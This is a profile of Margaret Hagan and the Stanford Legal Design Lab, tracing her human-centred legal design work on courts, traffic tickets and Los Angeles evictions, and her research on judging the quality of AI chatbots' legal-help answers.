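# Margaret Hagan: From Legal Design to AI for Access to Justice

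## Education, Open Law Lab and the founding of the Legal Design Lab

Margaret Hagan is an American lawyer and designer. She founded the Legal Design Lab at Stanford University and is its executive director. She also lectures at Stanford Law School and the university's Institute of Design (the "d.school"). According to her official biography, Stanford Law School's *Margaret Hagan*, she looks for ways to make the American civil justice system, which handles evictions, debts, divorces and other noncriminal disputes, work better for the people in it. Her work ranges from paper forms and websites to courthouse layouts and court rules. Since 2023 her lab has also studied generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, as ChatGPT does.

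### People in court without lawyers

In the United States, the state provides a lawyer to people who face serious criminal charges and cannot pay for one, but generally not to people who face eviction or debt claims. Stanford Law School's August 2026 announcement, *Stanford Law's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant*, puts civil filings in state courts at 20 million cases a year and estimates that 75 percent of them involve at least one party without a lawyer, known as a self-represented litigant.

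Often only one side has a lawyer. In Los Angeles County eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, the defendant's required written reply, and about a third of the cases ended in a default judgment, an automatic loss for a party who does not respond. Defaults alone do not prove injustice, since some of these tenants may have had no defence. But much of the case for Hagan's work depends on many tenants failing to respond even though they have defences that could delay or prevent the eviction. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds the lab's Los Angeles project, says in its project description, *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, that a large number of tenants are in this position.

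Legal aid groups, non-profits that give free civil legal help to people with low incomes, meet only part of the need. Hagan made this point to Daniel Rodriguez, then dean of Northwestern University's law school, in the Planet Lex podcast episode *Approaching Access to Justice with a Designer's Mindset* (2018). She said the rules on who may receive free help leave a great many middle-class people to use the courts without a lawyer. When Rodriguez asked for evidence that the problem was getting worse, she pointed to the large number of people who come to court without lawyers. That number is good evidence that the problem is large, but weaker evidence that it is growing.

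Access to justice is the ability to get help with a legal problem, and a fair resolution of it, whether or not one can pay a lawyer. Hagan tries to improve it by changing forms, services and procedures so that people can use them without a lawyer, rather than by adding more lawyers. Her method comes from human-centred design, in which designers study the people who will use a thing, build rough prototypes and test them with those people before settling on a solution. Legal design applies this method to legal documents, services, courts and rules.

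Hagan told the podcast of the law firm Orrick that designers developed the method for physical products and then for digital services, and that around the turn of the century it spread to finance, medicine and law under the name "design thinking". In *User-Centered Legal Design*, Hagan (2015) set the standard that people should find a design useful, usable and engaging. A legally flawless summons can still fall short if the tenant who opens it cannot tell what to do or by when.

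Hagan thinks lawyers tend to err by trusting their own intelligence and going straight to an answer, where a designer would first ask whom the problem affects and whether it is the real one. On Planet Lex, Rodriguez raised a criticism that social scientists make of such fieldwork, that it relies on anecdote. Hagan agreed that the approach is "highly anecdotal" and said a design team has to go back to large-scale data to check that the people it met are typical. She still thought the fieldwork worth doing, because the few people who decide what a new service looks like ought to know what the old one is like to use. Her answer justifies the interviews as a way to find problems, but it leaves open how anyone would know whether a redesign had solved them. This matters because a court that adopts a redesign applies it to thousands of people the team never met.

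### From international politics to law

Hagan, who is from Pittsburgh, earned three degrees before she studied law: an AB from the University of Chicago in 2003, an MA from Central European University in Budapest in 2004, and a PhD in international politics from Queen's University Belfast in 2008. She went to Belfast on a Marshall Scholarship, which the British government funds for American graduates. She received her law degree from Stanford in June 2013.

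Hagan started using drawing in her work during her doctorate. Terry Carter's 2013 profile, *How designer Margaret Hagan drew her way through law school*, reports that she was burnt out from typing her thesis on human rights and began to sketch complicated ideas because it soothed her. In an interview, Typeform's *How to design a better legal experience*, Hagan said she had written 500 pages of pure analysis that "no one's ever going to read". She resolved to do something creative next. She still arrived at Stanford intending to work on international human rights, and at first she felt out of place among students who took in information, memorised it and repeated it. She coped by drawing the law, with talking heads, speech bubbles and arrows from one thought to the next.

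In her first year she also took a class at the d.school. She and three teammates, from computer science, political science and electrical engineering, travelled twice to Nairobi to work with local organisations and the police on women's safety in the slums. They designed a service that would let women book trained escorts by mobile phone for the short walk between home and the bus stop. According to Carter, it collapsed because the police did not want to go into the slums. "We could prototype from Palo Alto, but not implement on the ground," Hagan said. Designers who work with courts face the same difficulty, because they rely on others to run what they design.

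In the Orrick interview, Hagan traces her turn to legal design to three classes she took in her third year. A course in legal informatics covered information systems and new legal technology start-ups. In the compulsory ethics class, Deborah Rhode, a scholar of the legal profession, talked a good deal about the access to justice crisis. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later a justice of the California Supreme Court, taught a d.school class on design for refugees, in which students worked with the United Nations on ways to bring education and communication into the camps. Hagan began to wonder whether the design methods from the refugee class, together with the new technology, could help with the crisis Rhode described. She gave this neat account in hindsight, and the Nairobi project suggests that her interest began before her third year, but the three classes do help explain why her later work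 combined design, technology and access to justice.

### Law Dojo and Open Law Lab

By then Hagan was already making things, including a study game called Law Dojo, which Carter traces to a tax exam. While preparing for it, she tried to phrase questions that would help her understand the answers, and the questions turned into a game. Her own post about the first version, Open Law Lab's *Law School Dojo*, describes a quiz made of everything she wished she had known before law school. She wrote more than 650 questions on basic doctrine, famous cases, legal Latin and trivia, drew all the images, and built the app with GameSalad, a game-making tool. It was in the app stores three weeks after the first sketches.

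Versions of the game for particular subjects came later, some free and some for $1.99. In 2013 people were downloading about 50 copies a day, and more before exams. That is a respectable figure for an after-hours hobby, and it shows that students liked the idea, though not whether they learned more law from the game than from a textbook.

Open Law Lab, the blog she started as a student, had more lasting effects. Its statement of purpose describes a personal project to document past, current and possible ways of widening access to justice through technology and design. It opened with five themes, each phrased as questions that a team could build from. "Illustrated Law" was about making text-heavy legal material visual. "Human Centered Dispute Resolution" covered online tools that would help people in a lawsuit reach an agreement they could live with long term. "Access to Justice 2.0" was about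 the mix of online and offline services that might bring in people without lawyers. The other two themes, legal education and law games, were closer to Law Dojo.

Many of the posts were drawings. Hagan published sketched notes of conference talks, flowcharts from her tax class, examples of good self-help guides, and comments on court reform. More recently, she has also posted about AI chatbots for legal help. In May 2013, a month before she graduated, Law Technology News (2013) reported that her drawings had "captivated the audience" at a Stanford conference. The blog Computational Legal Studies added Open Law Lab to its list of three law laboratories, at Harvard, Michigan State and Northeastern, and noted that it was the only one created and run by a student.

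That short list helps explain why Kim, Jackson and Sievert (2024) call the blog "one of the first concerted efforts" to say what design could do for law. Their chapter, *The Open Law Lab Blog*, appears in a Cambridge University Press book on legal design. Miso Kim had written with Hagan before, so this is praise from a colleague, but the contemporary notice in Computational Legal Studies supports the claim. Two of the three other labs had opened only in 2012, and Hagan had written up a set of design problems while the field was still about that small. Kim and colleagues also describe how legal design academics have struggled to win respect for their methods from American law faculties. To address this, they propose pairing new kinds of teaching with rigorous evaluation of what the students learn.

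Hagan has been open about claiming the field before she had any credentials in it. In *Better legal service by design*, Yves Faguy interviewed her during her year as a design fellow and asked what advice she had for students. She said she had picked the words "law and design", decided they were hers, and tweeted and drew about them, although "I am not trained in this at all". It worked well enough that in January 2020 the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi wrote that design thinking had become synonymous with her name in the legal industry. She also told Typeform that her blog was a way to be heard by open-minded judges, who have the power to change how a court runs.

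### Two founding dates

Stanford gives 2013 as the year the Legal Design Lab began but announced the lab as new in 2016, and both dates are correct because they mark different events.

After graduation Hagan spent 2013–14 as a fellow at the d.school, working out how to bring design methods into law. In November 2013, *The Program for Legal Tech + Design* (Hagan, 2013) announced a programme of that name, which she had started with Ron Dolin, a lawyer who had managed engineering programmes at Google and was now a research fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. Dolin was interested in efficiency and in putting law into a form that computers can process, while Hagan wanted to make it visible and usable. She told Carter that they would put "his engineering brain and my design brain together".

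The programme opened with a weekend design sprint on immigration. About 30 lawyers, technologists and designers learned about the legal problem over dinner, then had one full day to form a plan, build a crude prototype and then a better one, and test it with its intended users. By Saturday night, Hagan expected only tested ideas that someone could develop further, not a working product. She and Dolin also started an online Legal Design Toolbox for lawyers and students who had an idea but did not know how to build it.

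For a project on estate planning that year, the organisers brought in 12 people in their forties and fifties who differed in wealth and comfort with technology. Students then had to design for one of them. Faguy's interview gives the example of a 45-year-old divorced woman, a devout Christian with Chinese cultural norms. Hagan's point was that the students could not rely on guesses about "the general consumer on the street".

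On 2 February 2016 the law school gave the work a permanent place within it. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Center on the Legal Profession Announces New Legal Design Lab* (2016) presents the lab as a new initiative of that centre, which Rhode directed, with Hagan as head of the lab. It also mentions that Hagan had been working with students on legal services since 2013. Biographical notes from 2018 and 2020 call what she launched at the d.school the Program for Legal Tech & Design. Her present Stanford Law School biography calls it "the first version of the Legal Design Lab", and the lab's own page, Stanford Law School's *Legal Design Lab*, says she founded the lab in 2013. The work therefore dates from 2013, and its current name and place within the law school date from 2016.

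Hewlett Packard Enterprise and two large law firms, Orrick and Seyfarth Shaw, provided founding funding for the lab's formal launch. Student fellows worked on projects through the year, and the first full-time fellow, the Colombian lawyer Jose Fernando Torres, joined for 2016–17 to work on dispute resolution.

Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Launches Design Lab to Make Law More Accessible* (2016) highlighted several of the lab's early projects, including easy-to-understand courtroom signs and a tool for courts to text people with ongoing cases. According to the Stanford Law School announcement, this tool, the Court Messaging System, was intended for any court or legal service provider to use without modification to send information, reminders and coaching. The lab was also running a working group on how people find legal help online. Its other projects included Navocado, an online guide for volunteer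 lawyers representing undocumented children in immigration cases, and a search for ways to expand the free legal work done by law firms and corporate legal departments.

The users of those last two were lawyers, and the lab's stated goal at the time covered both clients who hire attorneys and people who have none. The lab now describes its field as public interest legal services. At the launch, Rhode cautioned that technology is "of limited help if the system remains opaque and complex". None of the projects had results to report yet. Hagan later set out her method in a book, *Law by Design*, and tried it in working courts.

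### Other posts and honours

Hagan's longest-running post outside Stanford is with the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, where she has directed the Task Force on Evictions, Housing Stability, and Equity since 2021. The task force drew up ten guidelines for residential eviction laws, and the association's House of Delegates approved them, according to ABA Journal's *Home Security*. The guidelines are recommendations, so any effect depends on legislatures adopting them.

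In 2020 the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), a research centre at the University of Denver, gave Hagan its Rebuilding Justice Award. It honoured her together with the late Mark Cady, chief justice of the Iowa Supreme Court, for work on family courts that starts from the people who use them (IAALS, 2020). She had been the institute's partner in Court Compass, a project that brought courts and communities together to redesign family courts. In her keynote, given online because of the pandemic, Hagan talked about evictions, which the pandemic had made more urgent. She is also a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors whose council elects new members from confidential peer nominations.

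## Law by Design, her teaching and her work in courts

Hagan released the first version of her book, *Law by Design*, on 2 February 2017, calling it a "working prototype" in her announcement, *Law By Design, the book* (2017). The book is free and self-published online, and it collects the notes and sketches she made while working out her method. When a reader asked for a PDF, she replied that she would make one after she had more feedback and had finished the fifth chapter. The Law Society of NSW's *FLIP Stream Quick Guide to Legal Design* (2021), a guide for Australian solicitors, lists the book among its references.

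Hagan starts her argument by criticizing how lawyers discuss innovation. In a passage reprinted in Stanford Law School's *In Print*, she says they usually either list all the barriers to change or join the technology experts in a "haze of technophilia" and predict that AI and data will transform or displace legal services. The two groups rarely talk to each other, and neither conversation produces anything a court could try soon. Hagan offers design as a way to come up with promising ideas and develop them quickly.

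In *Law by Design*, Hagan claims that combining law and design would have three benefits. Lawyers would experiment more when looking for solutions. They would pay more attention to clients and laypeople, and so build services that suit them better. Law would also offer new careers to people who had hoped to improve society but found that ordinary legal jobs did not let them. These new careers mostly benefit lawyers, and Hagan's own is a good example. Whether the public benefits depends on how well the new services work.

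### Her design process

Writing in Peer to Peer Magazine, a legal technology journal, Hagan divides the process into five steps: discover, synthesise, build, test and evolve.

In the discovery stage, a team learns what the problem is and whom it involves. Hagan wants designers to spend time with users and watch them, not just read about them or run quick surveys. The team then synthesises what it has learned into a brief that defines an audience and a problem. Her *Law Design Summit Workbook* (2017) includes an exercise for this called problem laddering. The team writes down its challenge, then moves up the ladder by asking why the problem exists and down by listing how it shows up. It then considers whether a problem higher or lower on the ladder would make a better project.

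In the build step, people come up with many ideas before settling on any, then turn the promising ones into rough prototypes. They test these with users and in live situations. To evolve the design, they work through the feedback, change the prototype and decide how to take it forward.

Hagan writes in Open Law Lab's *Design Process* that lawyers often get stuck before they build anything, because discussing and mapping a problem is more comfortable than making something. She advises them to aim for a version good enough to get feedback on. Her standard is that a product should be useful, usable and engaging, and she adds softer tests, such as whether it looks attractive and makes its user feel proud. All of these criteria measure a person's experience of the product, not whether it changes the outcome of their case.

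### Redesigning traffic court

In 2017 the lab took traffic court, which it saw as a problem of poverty as well as procedure, through most of these steps. According to the lab's own account, *Community testing of traffic court redesigns*, a two-month sprint in the spring produced five prototypes that seemed to suit both users and courts. In late summer, participants in a d.school training programme spent three days on the same problem. They interviewed more people at court and looked at it from the side of the police and traffic safety advocates. Over the summer the lab also developed four ideas far enough for people to try them:

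- **Visual guides:** maps and storyboards of a person's options, which the lab had already tried out in Alameda County's traffic court.
- **Fee-reduction form:** an online version of California's "Ability to Pay" application, then available only on paper, which asks the court to lower a fine because of financial hardship.
- **Ticket dashboard:** a mock-up of a website that would search every California county for a person's outstanding tickets, explain the options and generate a letter to the judge.
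- **Text-message coach:** an automated series of texts about procedure, with wording from courts' self-help sites so that the lab would not be giving unauthorised legal advice.

That autumn, ten students ran hour-long sessions with 17 people who had been through traffic court. The lab found them through Craigslist and the East Bay Community Law Center. Testers rated each prototype from 1 to 5 on three questions, then divided an imaginary $100 among the four. The lab published total scores, which work out to these averages (15 people's ratings for the text coach, 17 for the others):

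| Prototype | Likely to use it | Likely to improve the outcome | Easy to understand | Share of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-reduction form | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | $35 |
| Ticket dashboard | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | $31 |
| Visual guides | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 | $18 |
| Text-message coach | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | $16 |

How testers divided a fixed budget among the designs is more informative than their ratings. They said they were as likely to use the visual guides as the dashboard, but gave the guides little more than half as much money. People can rate everything highly on a five-point scale, particularly when a student from the design team is sitting with them, but they have to choose when they divide a fixed budget. With 17 people, though, the $4 gap between the form and the dashboard is too small to show which was better.

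The text coach shows how quick testing can find a tool's problems before a court pays for it. On the first day, the coach sent one message a minute and took no replies, and testers said it felt like spam. For the second day, the team rewrote it to ask a question and wait for the answer. This version did better, although people still wanted to know who was texting them and why.

Testers also struggled with the court's vocabulary. Even people who had been through several arraignments were baffled by the word "arraignment", and some who had received more than ten tickets still did not know their options. Many believed they had grounds to dispute a ticket but did not know how to put their case, so they loved the letter generator. They most wanted a diagnosis of their own case and a plan to follow. The lab's lawyers recognised this as what a lawyer provides, but the testers preferred a cheap tool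 that would show them what had worked in past cases.

In *The Justice is in the Details*, Hagan (2019) concluded from exploratory research on traffic court that visual design has value but courts need digital tools to engage people and affect outcomes. The 2017 scores support a narrower conclusion. The text coach, a digital tool, did worse than the visual guides on every measure. Testers favored tools that would get something done, such as lowering a fine or writing a letter, over tools that only explained the process. The outcome scores were predictions, since the sessions did not follow anyone's ticket through court.

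The lab also could not build much of what the testers wanted. A statewide dashboard would require courts and police to share data, and an easy hardship application would require the court to check a person's benefits directly with the agencies that pay them. As with the escort service in Nairobi, someone else would have to run these services. The lab presented its findings to Alameda County's court executives and discussed a possible pilot and study.

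### How she runs her project classes

Hagan did much of this work through her classes, in which students from different disciplines worked on a problem with an outside partner. In Prototyping Access to Justice, which she taught with the designer Kursat Ozenc, teams had to consider the staff who run a service as well as the people who use it. They moved from ideas on sticky notes to "Wizard of Oz" tests, in which a hidden person does the work of software that does not exist yet. One student team at the Legal Design Lab designed a picture booklet to replace the worksheets and spoken instructions that people got from a court help centre. Lasky's *Access to Justice by Design* describes a similar two-week course that Hagan taught at Northeastern University's law school in 2016, in which students observed housing court, looked for the points where people failed or became frustrated, and tested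 solutions.

Hagan gave Planet Lex a fuller account of a class on guardianship, the procedure by which a grandparent, for example, can get legal custody of a child whose parents are in drug rehabilitation. The procedure is slow and expensive, and most people attempt it without a lawyer. A Bay Area court asked the class which processes to change and where to spend money. Students spent three months interviewing judges, clerks, court investigators and grandmothers who had tried to become guardians. They did not interview the children, for ethical reasons. They then told the court what each group wanted. Hagan also proposed workshops where the groups would debate the trade-offs in person. She admitted that this was messier than a list of recommendations and could lead to outcomes the court did not control.

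She had practical reasons for choosing courts and family law. Judges and clerks see the access to justice crisis every day, and they can experiment without the bar suing them. In family law, almost everyone wants change, and there is rarely a rich opponent lobbying against it. In debt collection, some companies use the procedure against debtors, and she thought criminal justice was too fraught for beginners. These choices were sensible for a class, but they meant her students mostly tried the method where people already agreed that something should change.

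### Objections to the method

Hagan had conceded to Rodriguez that there was a reliance on anecdote. To guard against this, she looked to the policy labs that several governments had set up since 2012. These labs analyse large-scale data alongside their interviews.

She also told him that she often gets pushback from people who think her designs make the system too easy to use. They worry that some litigants will game the process or avoid paying their fines if they understand it better. Hagan accepted that some would, but she considers it a matter of dignity that everyone who deals with a court should know how it makes its decisions. She leaves the balance between openness and abuse to the people involved because she does not think the design team should dictate the values.

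The argument from dignity is the stronger part of this answer. A person who understands how to ask for a lower fine still has to qualify for one, and a court that relies on confusion to collect fines has a worse problem than abuse. Leaving the balance to the parties is less convincing. Hagan said that the lab and its partners discuss which users matter most, and that those users tend to get the most resources. When the partner is a court, it has a large say in which users those are.

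Some systems thinkers object that design is too "micro", and would rather predict outcomes with computer models than run tests and experiments. But Hagan told Rodriguez that designers should work on rules and whole institutions as well as forms and apps. She pointed to British Columbia's online tribunal, where reformers had changed how people resolve disputes instead of adding a nicer form to the old process.

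### From users to co-designers

By 2018 Hagan had become uneasy about her early practice. She and a few colleagues would observe a court, go back to Stanford to invent something, and test it briefly with users, making most of the decisions themselves. After seeing what had worked and thinking about the ethics, she wanted a service's intended users to help direct the work.

Hagan (2019), in *Participatory Design for Innovation in Access to Justice*, made the case for participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. She argued that lawyers had designed most access to justice technology around their own idea of what people need, and that the public had not adopted it. In Arizona, for example, a project installed legal information kiosks for Navajo and Hopi communities, but the communities did not use them.

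Her lab tried a cheap way to ask court users which reforms they wanted at a courthouse in Santa Clara County. Staff asked people waiting there to imagine that a foundation had hired them to make courts easier to use without a lawyer. Each person sorted ten ideas into four levels of funding, from nothing to $100,000, with no more than four ideas at any level. The favourite was a personal chat with a lawyer, librarian or court employee by phone or website, followed by virtual court appearances. Kiosks and paper explanations came last. In a similar exercise about where to offer legal help, people overwhelmingly chose public libraries. Each session took 20 minutes, and the team could easily recruit ten people in two hours. The divorce workshops that the lab ran with Court Compass in Massachusetts and Iowa cost much more, because former litigants attended for a full day and the organisers paid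 them for their time.

People in a waiting room can tell a court a great deal about what it is like to use, but they don't include those who never came. A tenant who never answers an eviction claim is not there to sort the cards, and may have quite different needs.

Hagan was also trying to win over the law faculties whose doubts Kim and colleagues describe. The field's vague boundaries must have made this harder. *Designing for Legal Practitioners* cites Hagan's 2020 work for a definition of legal design as a human-centred, participatory way to reform the legal system, but adds that the term also covers any effort to merge design with legal thinking. Such a broad definition makes it hard to test whether legal design works. Hagan's article *Legal Design as a Thing*, which Legal Design Lab's *Scholarly Publications* dates to 2020, presents a set of methods and a theory of how design could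 change the system. She also blogged about adapting the design process to produce research that academics would value, and about moving the lab from open-ended sprints towards evaluation.

### The Los Angeles eviction project

The lab's largest court project combines interviews with court data, as Hagan had said design work should. In January 2024, the lab and Stanford's Rhode Center, the law school's centre on the legal profession, began a partnership with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. The resulting report, *A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice*, by Engstrom, Knowlton, Hagan and two colleagues, came out in April 2025.

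The team analysed records of about 150,000 eviction filings and interviewed more than 100 court users. It also held focus groups, followed people trying to find their way through the court, and checked the court's websites and digital tools. The records showed that between 2019 and 2023 corporate landlords filed more evictions, the gap in legal representation widened, and fewer tenants filed answers. The interviews helped explain why tenants struggled. Tenants had trouble understanding notices and deadlines, and court staff often did not know where to send them for help. The Daily Journal's *Stanford study spurs Eviction Court reforms in LA County* (2025) describes a tenant who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed, then missed the five-day deadline to answer his landlord's lawsuit.

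Stanford Law School sorts the proposals into four groups. The court should collect better data from its documents and help services to learn what works. It should rewrite the information packet it sends to tenants and follow it with email and text alerts. It should work more closely with legal aid and community groups, starting with an online tool that directs people to suitable help. And it should build better digital tools, including one to help staff check that a landlord has met every legal requirement before the court enters a default judgment.

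In August 2026 Stanford Law School announced a grant from Stanford Impact Labs, which gives teams at this stage up to three years of support to test their solutions in practice. It will help the team evaluate an AI tool for referrals, another that looks for legal errors in default judgments, and an online system for resolving disputes. By then a randomised controlled trial of the new eviction notice was under way. The notice uses plainer language, has codes that link to the case documents and an online tool for filling in forms, and comes with text reminders. Because tenants are assigned a version at random, a difference in response rates would be good evidence that the redesign caused it.

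The Rhode Center's *LA Superior Court* describes the theories behind the trial, about whether better information can reach people without lawyers, as longstanding "but mostly untested". By then, Hagan and others had been redesigning that information for more than a decade. As of November 2026 the centre had reported no results from the trial or the other tools, so it is not yet known whether the new notice leads more tenants to answer, or whether those who do are more likely to keep their homes.

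## From search engines to chatbots: what makes a legal answer good

Hagan studied how people find legal help online well before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2016 paper on the internet as a legal help service, published in the Virginia Journal of Law and Technology, she set out to define standards for user-friendly services. A tenant with an eviction notice often starts with a search engine, so the help they get depends partly on which results appear first.

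Her lab's tests suggested that people trusted search engines more than other technology. In one, the team simulated software that noticed a housing problem in someone's Facebook or Twitter posts and offered to connect them with legal aid. Hagan told Planet Lex in 2018 that people found this inappropriate, though the lab had expected them to welcome it. They were suspicious even when the offer came from a government account. They liked the same offer on a Google results page, because they had gone to Google with a question and thought of it as wise and all-knowing.

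That trust is a problem if the results are poor. Hagan audited search engines as sources of legal help, judging them by the results they returned, first with Yue Li in 2020 and then with Nóra Al Haider in a 97-page article in 2023. The Legal Design Lab also worked on making legal aid easier for search engines to find. In 2021 Hagan wrote about how to get legal aid websites to "actually show up" in searches, and in January 2023 Al Haider published a technical guide on the subject.

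### Teaching software to recognise a legal problem

People often describe a problem without knowing its legal name or what area of law covers it. A tenant may write that the heat is off and the landlord won't fix it. In 2018 Hagan introduced the Legal Issues Taxonomy (LIST), a standard list of codes for legal problems. Software can learn to assign the codes if it has enough correctly coded examples of people's stories.

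Her lab and Suffolk University's LIT Lab built an online game called Learned Hands to produce those examples, with support from the Pew Charitable Trusts. Players read a person's story and mark the legal issues in it. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative*, players can earn credit for volunteer legal work, and developers can use the labelled stories to build tools that spot legal issues. Such a tool could send the tenant to the right page about repairs, but someone would still have to write the page.

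Chatbots were meant to answer the tenant directly. On Planet Lex, Rodriguez suggested that they might not be human-centred enough for legal work, and Hagan replied that people should test them and see. She thought even a simple chatbot could help with a transactional problem like a traffic ticket, but probably not with a divorce or custody dispute, which is long and emotional. She also worried that engineers were too confident about automating legal advice, and she wanted lawyers to push back on quality. When Rodriguez asked how to judge one AI system against another, she said she would probably leave that to computer scientists and linguists, though a few years later she was doing much of this work herself.

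### The turn to generative AI in 2023

In spring 2023 the Stanford Legal Design Lab and the Self-Represented Litigation Network held a one-hour online session on AI with court staff, legal aid lawyers, technologists, government employees and academics. The lab published the participants' ideas in June in *Opportunities & Risks for AI, Legal Help, and Access to Justice*. Participants thought AI could help staff take in new clients and write guides, help people prepare documents and get ready for hearings, and help managers train staff. They worried that people would rely on AI without checking its quality, that its answers would be wrong or biased, and that commercial interests would prevail over public ones.

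They also asked for benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with agreed right answers, to measure how well AI handles legal tasks. An hour of brainstorming could not show which proposals mattered most, but Hagan spent much of the next two years working on benchmarks. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Legal Help Crossover Event with computer scientists and lawyers* describes how Stanford researchers brought people from the justice system and computer scientists together in July to plan further work.

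Hagan was also one of about 40 authors of LegalBench, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether an AI model can do the kinds of reasoning lawyers do, such as spotting a legal issue or applying a rule to facts. A model could do well on these tasks and still give a tenant an answer the tenant could not use.

That autumn, students in her new class, AI for Legal Help, interviewed members of the public about chatbots. Hagan was also working out what counts as a bad answer. Her Stanford Legal Design Lab post, *How do we measure mistakes and harms of legal services?*, borrowed a distinction from medical safety research between a provider's error and the harm it causes. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell a tenant that they have 60 days to pay overdue rent before the landlord can sue. If the tenant sends the landlord a screenshot and the landlord gives in, the error does the tenant no harm. But the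 tenant could lose their home because of the same error if the landlord knew the law.

In December she presented a paper at a workshop of JURIX, a conference on legal information systems, in the Netherlands. In *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help*, Hagan (2023) proposed 22 criteria for judging an answer to someone's legal problem. Legal aid lawyers, staff of court help centres and people who run legal help websites reviewed them. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* sorts the criteria into six groups:

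| Group | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Fits the person's state or county, gives steps to take, asks for missing facts, points to forms and services, cites the law |
| Accuracy and depth | Gets the law, procedure and forms right, covers exceptions, avoids vague generalities |
| Presentation | Uses plain language, shows empathy, encourages the person to act |
| Fairness | Makes no assumptions about who the person is |
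| Informed use | Warns of possible mistakes, suggests talking to a local lawyer |
| Source | Draws on legal experts, non-profits or government, and local groups |

The source criteria are only a proxy for quality. A local legal aid group probably knows the county's deadlines better than a national company, but its web page could be out of date. Some criteria also conflict. Warnings about mistakes may protect people but also discourage them from acting. To use the list, an evaluator would need to know which criteria matter most.

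### What the public wanted

Lawyers, court officials and regulators often speak for the public in debates about legal AI. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, Hagan (2024) set out to balance their views with those of community members. In interviews and design sessions, she asked people whether, how and why they would use an AI tool for a legal problem such as an eviction notice. Participants compared simple and complex interfaces and described how they would want to use the tool to resolve the problem. In a spring 2024 interview, *Stanford Prof On Using Legal AI To Help Real People* (Poggio, 2024), Hagan said that many of the people her lab had interviewed, though not all, were excited about using AI for legal problems.

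To see how such people use a chatbot, her students held 43 interviews, about half over Zoom and half at the family courthouse in Santa Clara County (Stanford Legal Design Lab, 2024). Each person imagined coming home to an eviction notice, then tried to deal with it using ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat while the students watched.

People entered only 1.6 prompts on average. One newcomer to AI typed "renters rights". Average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 out of 6 before use to 3.4 after. This was not necessarily a good sign, because the students saw chatbots invent legal organisations and give incomplete lists of options without warning that they were incomplete. Some people who said they did not trust the tool still accepted details such as the number of days a local law required.

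The students also asked people to rate possible features from 0 to 6. A list of websites with more information scored highest, at 5.3. A location picker got 4.8, and a mark showing that experts had approved the information got 4.3. Warning labels scored 3.9, and a government logo next to official information scored 3.4. In practice, though, nobody used the button Bard already had for checking its answer against a web search.

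Another reason for caution is that the eviction was fictional. When a few people at the courthouse started typing in their own problems, the students steered them back to the fictional one to protect their privacy. This was responsible, but it meant that nobody had to decide whether to act on the chatbot's answer in a real case.

When asked what they would do next, people most often said they would call or write to someone. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study of actual chatbot use in the UK by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, also suggests that chatbots supplement other help. In Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, JUSTICE reports that a sixth of people with a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot, but only 6 percent had used a chatbot and nothing else. Some were frightened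 and wanted emotional support, which gives Hagan's empathy criterion more weight than a lawyer might expect.

### The 2024 quality rubric

A year after proposing the 22 criteria, Hagan returned to JURIX with a study of which ones mattered. Hagan explains in *Measuring What Matters* that 46 members of the public tried AI tools and said how useful and trustworthy they found them. Separately, 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria, and legal experts assessed real AI answers. The lab had adapted the game Learned Hands for this kind of rating. *Interviewing Legal Experts on the Quality of AI Answers*, from the Stanford Legal Design Lab, describes the game's "Battle Mode", in which a housing expert compares two AI answers to the same question, picks the better one and explains the choice aloud.

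Hagan used the results to write a rubric for scoring the quality of answers, based on four main criteria. Accuracy means the legal information is correct and comes with enough context about risky options. Actionability means the answer gives concrete steps. Empowerment means it helps people feel able to handle the problem, and strategic caution means it does not needlessly scare them out of acting.

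Hagan particularly values answers that people can act on. A chatbot that only tells a tenant that the landlord is breaking the state's tenant laws may be correct, but it doesn't tell the tenant what to do. In her better version, the chatbot tells the tenant to file a response soon, often within seven days, warns that the deadline may differ, and links to the county's forms and a local legal aid service. She thinks an answer like this can be more useful than a technically accurate one, even if it is slightly less precise.

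Her own example shows the danger of that trade-off. The Los Angeles tenant whose ceiling collapsed had five days to answer the lawsuit, so he would still have missed the deadline if he had relied on "often 7 days". To avoid that, he would have needed to notice the caveat and follow the links.

Even an accurate answer can do harm. A chatbot would be correct to tell tenants in many states that they may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make necessary repairs. But a tenant may not meet the legal conditions or may miss a strict procedural step, and many landlords respond by starting an eviction. The tenant then has to defend the decision in court, and tenants who have not followed the procedure often lose. Hagan wants the chatbot to explain that withholding rent is sometimes legal but very risky and hard to do correctly, and to refer the tenant to a tenants' rights organisation first. She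 would add similar warnings to advice about other "paper rights", such as recording the police or filing a complaint against an employer.

The rent warning is more useful than telling everyone to consult a lawyer because it names a specific danger and someone who may be able to help. Hagan found that too many warnings to consult a lawyer can stop people from acting at all, and most people who look for legal help online cannot get one.

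Hagan considers partly wrong answers more dangerous than completely wrong ones. People tend to trust AI by default, and a mostly sound answer gives them little reason to doubt the wrong detail, whereas an answer about the wrong kind of case might look odd. The study found that the most harmful errors were about procedure, such as a wrong deadline, court name or legal step. This limits her argument for less precise answers. A chatbot can simplify its explanation of why a landlord is at fault without doing much damage, but it cannot safely be vague about when the tenant has to respond.

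The public and the professionals both ranked citations to statutes and cases low. Most users do not read them, although some use them to check an answer or to show a landlord that they know their rights. Hagan had told Poggio that headlines about AI focused on invented cases, while most ordinary people were asking about rules, deadlines and their rights, and wanted a plan. She recommends using citations sparingly and explaining why they matter. The students' interviewees most wanted links to more information, so people who rank citations low may still want to check what they read.

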